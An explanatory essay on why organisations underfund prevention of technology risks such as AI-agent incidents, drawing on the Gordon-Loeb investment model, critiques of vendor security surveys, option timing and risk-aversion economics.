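# Why organisations that expect a technology risk still underfund its prevention

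## What it means to underfund prevention

Organisations often say they expect a serious loss from a technology and then spend little to prevent it. In a February 2026 survey for Arkose Labs, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, 97% of 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI expected AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to cause a material incident within a year. Their organisations allocated about 6% of their security budgets to that risk on average.

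People make similar complaints about cyber security in general, pandemic preparedness and adaptation to climate change. By contrast, in the late 1990s governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. An organisation underfunds prevention when it spends less than it ought to. There are at least three ways to define the amount it ought to spend, and they can give very different figures.

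### Prevention and expected loss

Prevention here means spending that lowers the chance or the size of a loss before it happens. Economists treat lowering the chance and lowering the size as separate activities. Requiring a second login code makes a break-in less likely, while a tested backup reduces the loss if one happens. The definition excludes insurance, which moves a loss to someone else without making it less likely or smaller, and spending on cleaning up afterwards.

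The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 10% yearly chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $1 million a year. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 model, the best-known economic model of security spending, treats this probability as the product of two others. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) writes the expected loss as *v* × *p* × *ℓ*, where *p* is the chance of an attack, *v* the chance that it succeeds against the existing defences, and *ℓ* the damage if it does.

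*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, found in interviews that senior executives mostly expressed the risk of a breach as an expected loss. But in the survey that followed, firms of every kind had trouble putting a dollar value on future breaches, and finance chiefs were less confident than technology chiefs that this could be done. Expected loss also doesn't show how the possible losses are distributed. A 10% chance of losing $10 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, but a mid-sized company would survive only the $10 million loss.

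### Three benchmarks

The least demanding test of underfunding is whether an organisation spends less on preventing a risk than it says it should. In the *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) by ISG, a technology advisory firm, 58% of respondents called their current security budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. In IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), only 11% of chief information security officers (the executives who run corporate security) said they had adequate staff. These answers are weak evidence of what an organisation believes, because security chiefs have an interest in larger security budgets and the people who set those budgets may disagree. A firm can also be sure that an incident is coming and see nothing worth buying to prevent it.

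The private optimum is the spending that serves the organisation best, counting only the losses it bears itself. Gordon and colleagues describe it as the level that minimises the combined cost of security and breaches. In the Gordon-Loeb model, spending an extra sum *z* lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*. If *p* is the chance of an attack and *ℓ* is the loss when one succeeds, the firm gains (*v* − *S*) × *p* × *ℓ* − *z*, and the private optimum is the *z* that maximises this gain. Each further dollar normally buys less protection, so the optimum leaves some risk in place. For the two families of protection that Gordon and Loeb studied, the optimum never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. A company that expects to lose $1 million a year and spends $300,000 on prevention may therefore be at its private optimum.

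The social optimum is the spending that serves everyone best, counting all losses, whoever bears them. It differs from the private optimum, the spending that is best for the organisation that could prevent the loss, whenever part of that loss falls on people outside the organisation. The White House Council of Economic Advisers concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that these external losses may lead companies to underinvest *rationally* in cyber security, which means a company can underinvest without anyone inside it making a mistake.

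*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this with a firm that chooses both how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defending it. If outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the firm loses, a planner acting for everyone behaves like a firm whose losses are (1 + *e*) times as severe. The planner never deploys more AI than the firm would, and sometimes deploys none, which leaves no reason to spend on defence. The social optimum can therefore be less of the activity, rather than the same amount with more prevention.

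Energy economists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they were arguing over why households and firms did not buy efficient equipment that seemed to pay for itself. In *The Energy-Efficiency Gap*, Jaffe and Stavins (1994) pointed out that the size of the gap between actual and "optimal" efficiency depended on how "optimal" was defined. They counted five definitions in use, each giving a different gap.

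### One risk, three verdicts

Suppose an organisation faces a 10% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. It would bear $4 million of the loss, and its customers and other outsiders would bear the remaining $6 million. A control that costs $500,000 a year would eliminate the risk.

For the organisation, the control saves 10% of $4 million, or $400,000 a year. That is $100,000 less than the control costs, so the organisation does best not to buy it. For everyone together, the control saves 10% of $10 million, or $1 million a year, which is twice its price. Spending nothing is therefore the private optimum and also $500,000 a year below the social optimum. (In the terms of the AI-deployment model, outsiders lose $1.50 for each dollar that the organisation loses, so the planner multiplies the private saving of $400,000 by 2.5.)

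Whether going without the control counts as underfunding depends heavily on the probability. The control breaks even for the organisation at a yearly chance of 12.5% and for society at 5%, so between those figures it is worth funding for society but not for the organisation. Few organisations can tell a 10% risk from a 13% one, though the two fall on opposite sides of the organisation's break-even point.

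An organisation can underfund prevention by its own stated beliefs even when the spending would not benefit it financially. Suppose its risk register puts the chance of an incident at 15%, when it is really 10%. By its own figures, a $500,000 control would save it $600,000 a year, so it underfunds prevention if it doesn't buy the control. At the true odds, not buying is still the right choice for its own finances. An outsider who sees only an empty budget line cannot tell whether the organisation is being inconsistent, prudent or careless about other people.

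### Why a share of the budget settles little

These tests depend on the expected loss, the part of it that the organisation bears, and how much a given sum would reduce the loss. The share of a budget that goes to a risk, such as 6%, doesn't show any of the three.

One problem with a percentage is that it leaves out the size of the budget. In *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, Jones (2026) reported data from the advisory firm IANS showing that yearly security budgets run from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. Six per cent of the budget is $1.8 million or more at the top of that range, but about $60,000 at the bottom, which is less than the salary of one security engineer.

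Security's share of a budget also changes when the total budget changes. According to IANS, security budgets grew by 4% on average in 2025 but fell from 11.9% to 10.9% of spending on information technology (IT), because the rest of IT spending grew faster. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* summarises a benchmark of retail and hospitality companies in which security spending rose by almost a third in a year, from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, while its share of the IT budget barely changed, ending at 5.8%. That share is inconsistent with another figure in the same benchmark, which put IT spending at 3.9% of revenue and would therefore imply a security share near 19%. Different companies may have answered different questions, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on any single ratio.

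An average share is also a poor measure of where new money is going. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, reported that 69% of 500 US security executives named AI as a focus for additional spending. Some of that money is for defenders' AI tools and is unrelated to the risk from AI agents. But even if every new dollar went to one risk, a 5% increase in the budget would raise that risk's share by less than five percentage points.

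What the money buys also matters. Many companies compare their spending with averages published by Gartner, a research firm, but Gartner (2016) warned its clients against doing so. A company can match its peers' spending and still be "extremely vulnerable" because it has bought the wrong things. Among the lowest-spending fifth of organisations, Gartner found some that were insecure and spent too little, and others whose simple, well-kept systems needed less protection.

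Much security spending sits under other headings. Network equipment has built-in security functions, the help-desk budget may pay for desktop protection, and the personnel department may pay for training. According to Gartner, many organisations do not know what they spend on security. The problem is likely to be worse for a risk as new as AI agents. Agents act through login credentials, so tighter control over who and what can log in reduces the risk they pose, but a company will probably record the cost as identity management. In the Arkose Labs survey, 10% of organisations did not track spending on AI-agent risk separately.

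Better evidence of underfunding would be a specific control that the organisation knew about but declined to buy, even though, by a named benchmark, it would have saved more than it cost. Such evidence is much rarer than survey percentages.

### The candidate explanations

Researchers, officials and security managers have proposed several reasons for the pattern. *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2017) grouped explanations in the energy-efficiency debate into market failures, behavioural anomalies, and errors of modelling and measurement, and the same groups can be used here. A misleading survey is a measurement error. If spending little is sound, the analyst has made the error, by leaving out a cost or overrating a benefit. Losses that fall on others are a market failure, as is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part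 of the loss. The remaining explanations concern how organisations work internally and are closest to the behavioural group.

| Explanation | Benchmark that spending would miss | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys mislead | Possibly none | Answers about expected incidents do not predict spending |
| Spending little is sound | None, or only the social optimum | Organisations buy controls that save them more than they cost and decline the others |
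| No one department owns the risk | Own beliefs, private optimum | Spending rises after the organisation names an owner with a budget |
| Budgets copy last year's | Own beliefs, private optimum | The split between risks stays put when expected losses change |
| Prevention earns no credit | Private and social optimum | Leaders gain more from responding to a loss than from preventing one |
| Losses fall on others | Social optimum | Spending rises when the organisation has to pay for outsiders' losses |
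| Someone will come to the rescue | Social optimum | Spending falls where outside help is more certain |

Few observations fit only one row. Gordon and colleagues studied four companies that had suffered major breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and found that firms raise security spending immediately and significantly afterwards. This could be because prevention earns no credit until a loss makes the need visible, because the firm has just learned that its risk was larger than it thought, or because it had deliberately held its money back until it knew where the attack would come, which Gordon and colleagues call a wait-and-see approach. A comparison with competitors would help to separate these explanations. A rival that reads about the breach gets much of the same information without the public embarrassment, so if it also raises its spending, learning is the likelier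 cause.

Survey correlations have a similar weakness. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* found that companies invest more in cyber security when they treat it as an important part of their internal controls over financial reporting. Treating it that way could increase investment by making the finance chief answerable for the risk. Or companies that already cared about security may be more likely to classify it that way.

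In the IANS data for 2026, as Muncaster reported, the two organisational factors that mattered most for growth in security budgets were a company's ownership and its financial performance. Some 71% of venture-backed companies increased their security budgets, against 52% of listed companies. Neither factor measures expected loss. A budget that follows the company's finances could be a habit that ignores risk, or it could be a sensible response to a shortage of cash, in which case the company isn't underfunding prevention by the private benchmark.

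The explanation that surveys mislead has to come first, because most of the others assume that the gap between expected risk and spending is real. If a company's statement that it expects an incident is a poor guide to how much it expects to lose, comparing that statement with the share of its budget spent on prevention does not show whether it underfunds prevention.

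## What surveys of expected risk actually measure

The 97% in Arkose Labs's survey is the share of respondents who expected a "material incident", and it does not measure how much they expected to lose. Arkose Labs defined the term broadly to include financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure, whether from outside attacks or from a company's own AI agents. An agent that emails the wrong invoice to forty customers could qualify, and so could one that lets a thief copy every customer record. The survey report mentions an average cost above $4.5 million, but that is a worldwide figure for data breaches in general, not an estimate from the respondents.

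The headline of the Arkose Labs (2026) press release announcing the results replaced "material" with "Large-Scale". Anyone who read only the headline would have taken the 97% as a forecast of something much worse than the definition required.

Other surveys show how much such a figure can depend on the definition chosen. According to Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data-security company Rubrik supported, 98% of organisations have already had a "disruptive" incident involving an AI agent. If that is roughly right, an organisation could expect another within a year without being especially alarmed. Kroll (2026), a risk advisory firm, found that 76% of organisations had suffered a security incident involving AI in the past two years, while 27% reported costs above $1 million. Kroll sells security advice too, but its second figure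 at least gives some idea of the size of the loss.

### What the margin of error covers

Arkose Labs calls its results statistically valid, with a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points. The standard formula for that margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of respondents and *p* is the share who gave a particular answer. Pollsters usually quote the largest margin, which occurs at *p* = 0.5. With 300 respondents, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/300), or 5.66 points, which is evidently the source of Arkose Labs' figure. For an answer given by 97% of respondents, the margin is only about 2 points.

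The margin-of-error formula measures only the chance variation in a random sample. Arkose Labs lists its respondents' functions, regions and industries, but its method note doesn't give a response rate or explain how TechStudio, the marketing company's unit that ran the survey, found the 300 respondents. If TechStudio had recruited mostly people who already worried about AI agents, the margin would still have been 5.6 points.

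*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016), a critique by two Microsoft researchers, shows that people affected by a problem can badly distort an estimate if they are more likely to answer than everyone else. If half of all security leaders expect an incident and are five times as likely to take part as the other half, the survey will find that 83% expect one. To turn a true 50% into 97%, the worried half would have to be about 32 times as likely to respond. Self-selection alone is therefore a poor explanation of the Arkose Labs result, and the breadth of the definition probably contributed more.

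### Sponsors, wording and respondents

Arkose Labs promotes its own anti-fraud product in its press release, a few paragraphs after the findings. A sponsor can influence a survey without tampering with answers, because it chooses the topic, the wording and which results to publish. Some published results also contain little information. Darktrace, another security vendor, reported in *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 92% of security leaders were "concerned" about the use of AI agents. That figure doesn't measure how likely they think an incident is, how much they expect to lose or what they would pay to prevent it.

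A survey question can presuppose its answer. Arkose Labs asked respondents for their biggest concern about AI agents that current tools "are not adequately designed to address". A leader who thought the tools were adequate had no natural way to reply. Arkose Labs also reported that 87% agreed that agents with legitimate credentials are a greater insider threat than human employees. People tend to agree with statements put to them, so a neutral question, such as which of the two is the greater threat, would probably have produced a lower figure. Agreement also varied by job. All of the AI executives agreed, but only 76% of the identity leaders did, whose teams already manage automated accounts and who may know the problem best.

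Near-unanimous answers also rule out the obvious test of whether beliefs guide spending, which is to compare what companies that expect an incident spend with what other companies spend. If 97% of 300 respondents expect an incident, only nine don't, which is too few for the comparison.

The respondents may also be the wrong people to ask about budgets. A head of fraud prevention may have only a rough idea of what the security department spends on AI agents. Even a company's security lead can be unsure about money. For its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) questioned the person most responsible for cyber security in each business, and 22% of them did not know whether the business had any cyber insurance.

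The Arkose Labs respondents may not control the 6% either. About 76% of them said their top executives were not deeply involved in decisions about AI-agent security or did not understand the risks well, so the gap between the 97% and the 6% may reflect disagreement within companies.

The low spending looks less odd given that 78% of the same respondents believed their current tools could distinguish malicious AI agents. At least 75% must therefore have believed this while also expecting a material incident within a year. Those views are compatible if the expected incidents are small or come from the company's own non-malicious agents. About 72% worried about whether their defences would keep up as attacks evolved, but a worry about later years is a weaker reason to spend heavily now.

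### How a few answers can make a total

Surveys that do ask about money have a different weakness. Florêncio and Herley examined estimates of what cyber crime costs the public, which typically come from asking a few thousand people what they lost and scaling up. If 1,000 people stand for a population of 200 million, each dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national total, so a single claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion.

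In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and excluded two answers that it judged not to be genuine cases. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, roughly tripling the total. The Commission's published estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Unless identity theft really fell and rose that sharply, these estimates are mostly noise.

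Errors in surveys of cyber-crime losses don't cancel out, because a reported loss can't be less than zero but can be exaggerated without limit. "Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys" compares them with sex surveys, where a cross-check exists. Men report between three and nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of each. Most of the difference comes from a small number of men who claim a hundred partners or more. Cyber-crime surveys have no similar cross-check, so Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the mean loss with the median, and would discard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of concentration. When the mean is many times larger than the median, a handful of respondents account for most of the total.

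One extreme answer can't distort a yes-or-no percentage much, since one respondent out of 300 can move it by only a third of a percentage point. It could distort the 6% budget share more, because that figure is a mean, and Arkose Labs published no median to compare it with. If 95% of companies answered 4% and the other 5% answered 44%, perhaps because they had counted everything they spend on AI, the mean would be 6% even though the typical company spent 4%.

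### A random sample of British businesses

DSIT's survey is a useful contrast, because the department has no product to sell and its contractor, the polling firm Ipsos, drew businesses at random from a commercial database. Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, calling each number at least seven times unless it got an answer sooner. The margin of error is at most 2.6 percentage points. Still, only 7% of the businesses in the sample took part, or 13% after Ipsos excluded dead numbers and ineligible firms. DSIT also warns that organisations may give answers that flatter them, and that victims of serious attacks may be less willing to take part.

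Senior managers at 72% of the businesses treated cyber security as a high priority. What the businesses did about it depended heavily on their size:

| | All businesses | Large businesses (250 or more staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers treat cyber security as a high priority | 72% | 100% |
| A board member is responsible for it | 31% | 68% |
| Has a formal plan for responding to incidents | 25% | 76% |
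| Trained staff in the past year | 19% | 84% |
| Requires two-factor authentication | 47% | 90% |
| Reviews risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |

The gap between priority and action looks enormous across all businesses, but most have fewer than ten employees, and a café with four staff may be right not to have a formal incident plan. Far more businesses had cheap basics such as up-to-date malware protection (81%) and firewalls (74%). Large businesses did much more, though about a quarter had no formal plan for a risk that all of them called a high priority. Calling a risk a high priority is easy when the question doesn't ask what the company would give up. In large firms, the person answering was also often describing senior managers' views rather than their own.

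The survey also shows that an expected incident can cost very little. In the previous year, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack, most often phishing (fraudulent messages that trick staff into giving access or information). The median estimated cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0. Among medium and large businesses it was £30, and 95% of them put the cost at £10,000 or less. These figures cover many incidents too minor to count as "material", and DSIT cautions that a survey of this size can miss rare and very expensive attacks. This year the department stopped publishing mean costs, partly because a few organisations can account for most of the total.

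Of the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had at least one security practice to manage its risks. This figure is better evidence of weak protection than a budget share, because it measures whether a company acted. It doesn't show how many of the others had a risk worth managing.

### Do stated beliefs guide spending?

Two studies that matched survey answers with real financial decisions suggest that, despite the evidence above, it goes too far to dismiss what executives say in surveys as noise. Economists held a similarly sceptical view of surveys for decades.

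*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) uses a quarterly Duke University survey that asks US finance chiefs what percentage change they expect in their company's earnings and capital spending over the next 12 months. The economists matched some of the answers with company accounts, which gave them 1,133 firm-level observations between 2005 and 2012. Expected earnings growth predicted both firms' planned investment and what they later invested, even after the economists allowed for standard predictors such as financial constraints, uncertainty and Tobin's q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets.

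The finance chiefs' forecasts helped predict investment but were not very accurate. Their errors were predictable from information that was public at the time, such as past profits, and some evidence suggests that they were extrapolating from the recent past. A firm that judges the danger from AI agents by how few incidents it had last year could spend what its beliefs call for and still spend too little. Some of the link between forecasts and investment may also come from investment influencing forecasts, since a finance chief who has already approved a new factory will naturally forecast higher earnings.

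*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly beliefs affect behaviour. Every two months from February 2017 to June 2020, the investment company Vanguard surveyed a nearly random sample of its US clients, who held more than half a million dollars there on average. It collected 46,419 responses, which the researchers linked to the clients' accounts. The clients gave numerical estimates, including the probability that the stock market would fall by more than 30% over the next year.

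Clients who expected higher returns held more shares, but each extra percentage point of expected return went with only 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares, about a tenth of what a standard model of investment predicts. Giglio and colleagues ruled out careless answers as the main reason for this weak response. The response was about three times as strong for an investor who paid attention, traded often, felt confident and held a tax-advantaged account. Changes in beliefs barely affected when people traded, but they did affect the direction and size of the trades people made.

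Neither study is about prevention, and a household choosing shares is very different from a company setting a security budget. Still, together they make it plausible that sincere expectations can have a weak effect on spending, so a small budget doesn't prove that the people who forecast trouble were exaggerating. They also make it plausible that survey answers predict behaviour best when, as in both studies, people with a say over the money give numerical forecasts and researchers check what those people did against records. The Arkose Labs survey did not meet these conditions.

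### Money for AI and money against its risks

Even a good measure of belief is useless if the analyst compares it with the wrong spending. The consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed 500 senior security leaders at US companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Of these leaders, 96% called AI-enabled attacks a significant threat, and the share of companies that devote at least a quarter of their security budget to AI was expected to rise from 9% to 48% within two years. Together, the two figures appear to show whole companies rushing to meet the threat, which would contradict Arkose Labs.

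In EY's full report, *AI in cybersecurity 2026*, the budget figure covers "AI solutions for cybersecurity specifically", meaning AI tools that help a company defend itself, rather than spending on AI risks in particular. A tool that sorts suspicious emails counts towards the figure whether a person or a machine wrote the emails. Restricting what the company's own AI agents can access would count only if the company bought an AI product to do it.

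In November 2025, Arkose Labs (2025) announced that enterprises were dedicating a third of their security budgets to AI. In its February 2026 survey, the share for AI-agent risk was about 6%. The first figure is about adopting AI and the second is about the danger from agents, so the difference between them does not show that companies cut their spending. The two categories also overlap, since an AI tool that monitors other AI agents belongs in both.

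### What a better survey would ask

A survey that could detect underfunding would need four answers from each company:

- **Probability.** What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that AI agents will cause the company a loss of more than $100,000 in the next 12 months? More than $1 million? More than $10 million?
- **Size of the loss.** If it happens, how much would the company itself pay, and how much would fall on customers and others?
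- **Effect of extra money.** If the company spent another $500,000 on prevention next year, what would those chances become?
- **Actual spending.** What did the company spend last year on reducing this risk, according to its accounts and including money under other headings?

The finance chief and the security chief should answer separately. Comparing their answers would show whether they disagree about the risk or the company is ignoring it. Surveying the same companies each year would show whether spending changes when the answers do. Vanguard's clients could answer probability questions in much the same form, and most security executives should find them no harder.

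Three hypothetical companies each spend $600,000 a year on AI-agent risk, and each is certain it will have an incident within the year. The first expects the incident to cost $50,000, so spending another $500,000 on prevention could never pay for itself. The second sees a 10% chance that the cost will reach $20 million and thinks the extra money would lower that chance to 9%. This would save $200,000 a year on average, so by its own estimates it is right not to spend more. The third sees a 30% chance of the same loss and thinks the extra money would lower it to 25%, which would save an average of $1 million a year, twice what it would spend. All three would have been part of the 97%, but only the third is underfunding prevention by its own estimates.

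## When spending little is a sound decision

The company with a 10% chance of losing $20 million was right not to spend more, because the danger was real but the extra money would have reduced it too little. The same is true of some losses that are almost certain. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its divisions. So many employees and business contacts know of the sale that word will probably get out, and monitoring them all would cost a lot while barely lowering the chance of a leak.

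### The Gordon-Loeb model step by step

The model covers a firm that protects one set of information, such as a customer list, over a single period. Spending an extra sum *z* lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers *S*, but by less than the one before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. *L* is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that an attack comes. Without extra spending the expected loss is *vL*, and the firm's net gain from spending *z* is (*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*.

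This gain is largest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. In symbols, −*S*′ × *L* = 1, where *S*′ is the rate at which *S* changes as spending rises (*S*′ is negative, hence the minus sign). The firm should spend up to that point, because each further dollar saves less than a dollar. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero, however likely the breach.

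To get further, Gordon and Loeb had to choose a formula for *S*, and they tried two families. In the first, *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1)^*b*, where *a* and *b* measure how effective the spending is and *b* is at least 1. In the second, *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1), which makes protection extremely expensive when a breach is almost certain before any spending. With *a* = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, a firm whose *S* follows the second formula should spend nothing if *v* is below about 10% or above about 70%.

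The 37% limit comes from these formulas. The second can be written as *S* = *v* × e^(−*cz*), with *c* = −*a* × ln *v*, so each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Solving the condition gives *z* = ln(*cvL*)/*c*. The best spending as a share of the expected loss is then ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *cvL*. This share peaks at 1/e, or 36.8%, when *x* = e. In the first family, the largest possible share is (*b*/(*b* + 1))^(*b* + 1), which is 25% when *b* = 1, 30% when *b* = 2, and rises towards 1/e as *b* grows.

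### A 97% chance of losing $4.5 million

Suppose a firm is sure to face an attack, has a 97% chance of a breach (*v*) and would lose $4.5 million (*L*). These figures match the Arkose Labs survey, but there 97% was a share of respondents, not a probability. The expected loss is $4.365 million. With the simplest formula for the chance of a breach after spending *z*, *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), spending is best when (*az* + 1)² = *avL*, so *z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*.

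Spending 1/*a* dollars halves the chance of a breach, so if *a* is 0.00001, halving it costs $100,000. Then *avL* is 43.65, its square root is about 6.61, and the best amount to spend is about $561,000, or 13% of the expected loss. The first $100,000 cuts the expected loss by almost $2.2 million. Once the firm has spent $561,000, another $100,000 would cut it by only $87,000.

If *a* is 0.0000001, halving the chance of a breach costs $10 million. The first dollar spent then reduces the expected loss by 44 cents, so the firm should spend nothing on prevention, even though a breach is almost certain.

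| Cost of halving the chance | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | 0% | 97% |
| $1.1 million | $1.1 million | 25% | 49% |
| $100,000 | $561,000 | 13% | 15% |
| $10,000 | $199,000 | 5% | 5% |

Firms with middling controls should spend the most, because a little money is enough when controls are very good and no amount is worthwhile when they are very bad. An outsider who compares only budgets would see that the firms in the top and bottom rows both spend little, although one has a 97% chance of a breach and the other 5%.

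### How firm is the 37% limit?

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every formula that fits their assumptions, and it doesn't. Hausken's *Returns to information security investment* (2006) gave the earliest counterexamples by dropping the assumption that the first dollar spent is the most effective. One of his alternatives is a logistic curve, on which early spending achieves little until the defences reach a useful scale.

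Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objected that this departs a long way from the original model, and looked for a counterexample within that model. He supposed that a firm can eliminate a risk by spending an amount *b*, with *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for spending *z* up to *b*. With *k* just above 2, the optimal spending can approach 50% of the expected loss, and a small change to the formula makes it fit all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. If *k* can fall towards 1, the limit rises to almost 100%.

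When *k* is close to 1, each dollar reduces the risk by nearly the same amount until the risk is gone, so the firm has no reason to stop early. If $4 million would remove the whole $4.365 million expected loss in this way, the firm should spend the full $4 million. Many real controls also require a large sum before they give any protection. Gordon and Loeb say that their limit depends on there being no such fixed costs, and that the best share to spend is higher where they exist.

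The two Gordon-Loeb formulas also assume that the chance of an attack stays fixed, whatever the firm does. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker also chooses how much to invest, and the defender's best spending is generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure. The 37% figure therefore depends on two convenient formulas, and a firm that spends 45% of its expected loss isn't necessarily wasting money. It is much safer to rely on the rule behind the figure, which is to stop spending when another dollar of prevention would save less than a dollar.

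### Waiting to learn more

The Gordon-Loeb model covers a single period, so the firm has to decide now. *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (Tatsumi and Goto, 2010) extended it to include when to invest. That paper and others, including *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos et al., 2018), treat security spending like a financial option, where the right to buy later is itself valuable. Gordon and Loeb had made a similar case for the wait-and-see approach that the study for the Department of Homeland Security describes.

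Suppose a $1 million system would protect a firm's AI agents against one kind of attack. There is a 50% chance that criminals start using that attack, in which case the system would save $3 million over its life. Otherwise it would save nothing. Buying now would gain the firm $500,000 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours it.

Suppose a $1 million system would prevent $3 million in losses if criminals took up a new kind of attack, and there is a 50% chance that they will. Buying the system now gives an average gain of $500,000. But if the firm will know within a year whether criminals have taken up the attack, it could wait and buy the system only if needed. If the attack comes, the firm loses $400,000 in the first year and still gains $1.6 million ($3 million − $400,000 − $1 million). If it doesn't, the firm spends nothing. The average gain from waiting is therefore $800,000.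 Buying now becomes the better choice if the first year's loss would exceed $1 million.

A firm that was 97% sure of that particular attack should wait only if the first year's loss would be below about $31,000. But a firm that is 97% sure of *some* incident may not know which of its agents will cause it or how, and money spent on the wrong control does nothing. The argument for waiting requires the firm to be working out which control it needs, and to be able to buy it quickly once it knows. It doesn't apply to a company that has postponed the decision for three budget rounds and learnt nothing.

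### Why a cautious firm may spend less

Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm cares only about averages. They add in a footnote that a more risk-averse firm, one that would pay extra to avoid a gamble, would spend more on security. But Dionne and Eeckhoudt had shown in 1985 that greater risk aversion doesn't always increase spending that lowers the chance of a loss, because the firm may pay for protection and suffer the loss anyway, which leaves it worse off than if it had done nothing.

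Say a firm has $10 million and a 97% chance of losing $8 million. For $900,000 it can cut the chance to 85%. The average saving is 12% of $8 million, or $960,000, so a firm that cares only about averages would pay. But there is an 85% chance that the firm would pay and still take the loss, leaving it with $1.1 million instead of $2 million. Suppose the firm is risk-averse in the sense that losing half its money is equally bad however much it has. It would value its position at about $2.1 million without the protection and $1.5 million with it, so it should not buy the protection.

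If the same $900,000 instead cuts the chance of the loss from 13% to 1%, the average saving is still $960,000, but the cautious firm now gains the equivalent of about $800,000, because it will almost certainly avoid the loss.

In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter (2016) found the same pattern when the party at risk can also save money. More risk aversion always leads to more spending on reducing the size of the loss, but it leads to more spending on lowering the probability only if the probability is small enough. In *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection*, Peter and Zhang (2026) extended part of this to measures that do both at once, and again found that the effect of risk aversion changes at a threshold probability. A cautious company that is nearly sure of a break-in may therefore be right to put its money into backups and spare cash and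 spend little on its outer defences. It is hard to say how often this explains real budgets. The argument matters most for firms that one bad incident could ruin, and much less for a large company whose shareholders also own many other companies.

### Not averting every catastrophe

Governments face several large risks at once. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be wrong to avert them all, even if averting each one alone is worth more than it costs.

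In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve what society consumes. Preventing either means giving up 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. With the other catastrophe still looming, society would be willing to give up as much as 40% to avert one, so each project passes the usual test. Martin and Pindyck then score total welfare, where a number closer to zero is better:

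| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Avert neither | −5.00 |
| Avert one | −4.62 |
| Avert both | −4.73 |

Paying for the first project makes society poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. After averting one catastrophe, society would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the other, which would still cost 35%. Starting with the worst threat and working down the list doesn't always give the best policy either. In another example, with three catastrophes, the best policy is to avert the second and third but not the first, although averting the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost.

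The result holds only if the projects are huge or very numerous. For small projects, Martin and Pindyck keep the ordinary rule of doing everything that is worth more than it costs. A government can't use their argument to refuse a programme that costs 0.01% of national income, unless it has thousands of others of similar merit. A company whose security budget is under 1% of revenue can't use the argument either.

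### What breaches cost the companies that suffer them

Whether companies are at their private optimum depends on how much they lose. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, studied 12,000 cyber incidents from a private dataset that the firm Advisen compiled for insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), the typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly a typical company's yearly budget for information security, and most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. Romanosky compared this with an estimate that businesses lose 5% of revenue to fraud, and said that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote more bluntly that it often makes business sense to underspend and pay for the breaches,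 which isn't underfunding by the private benchmark.

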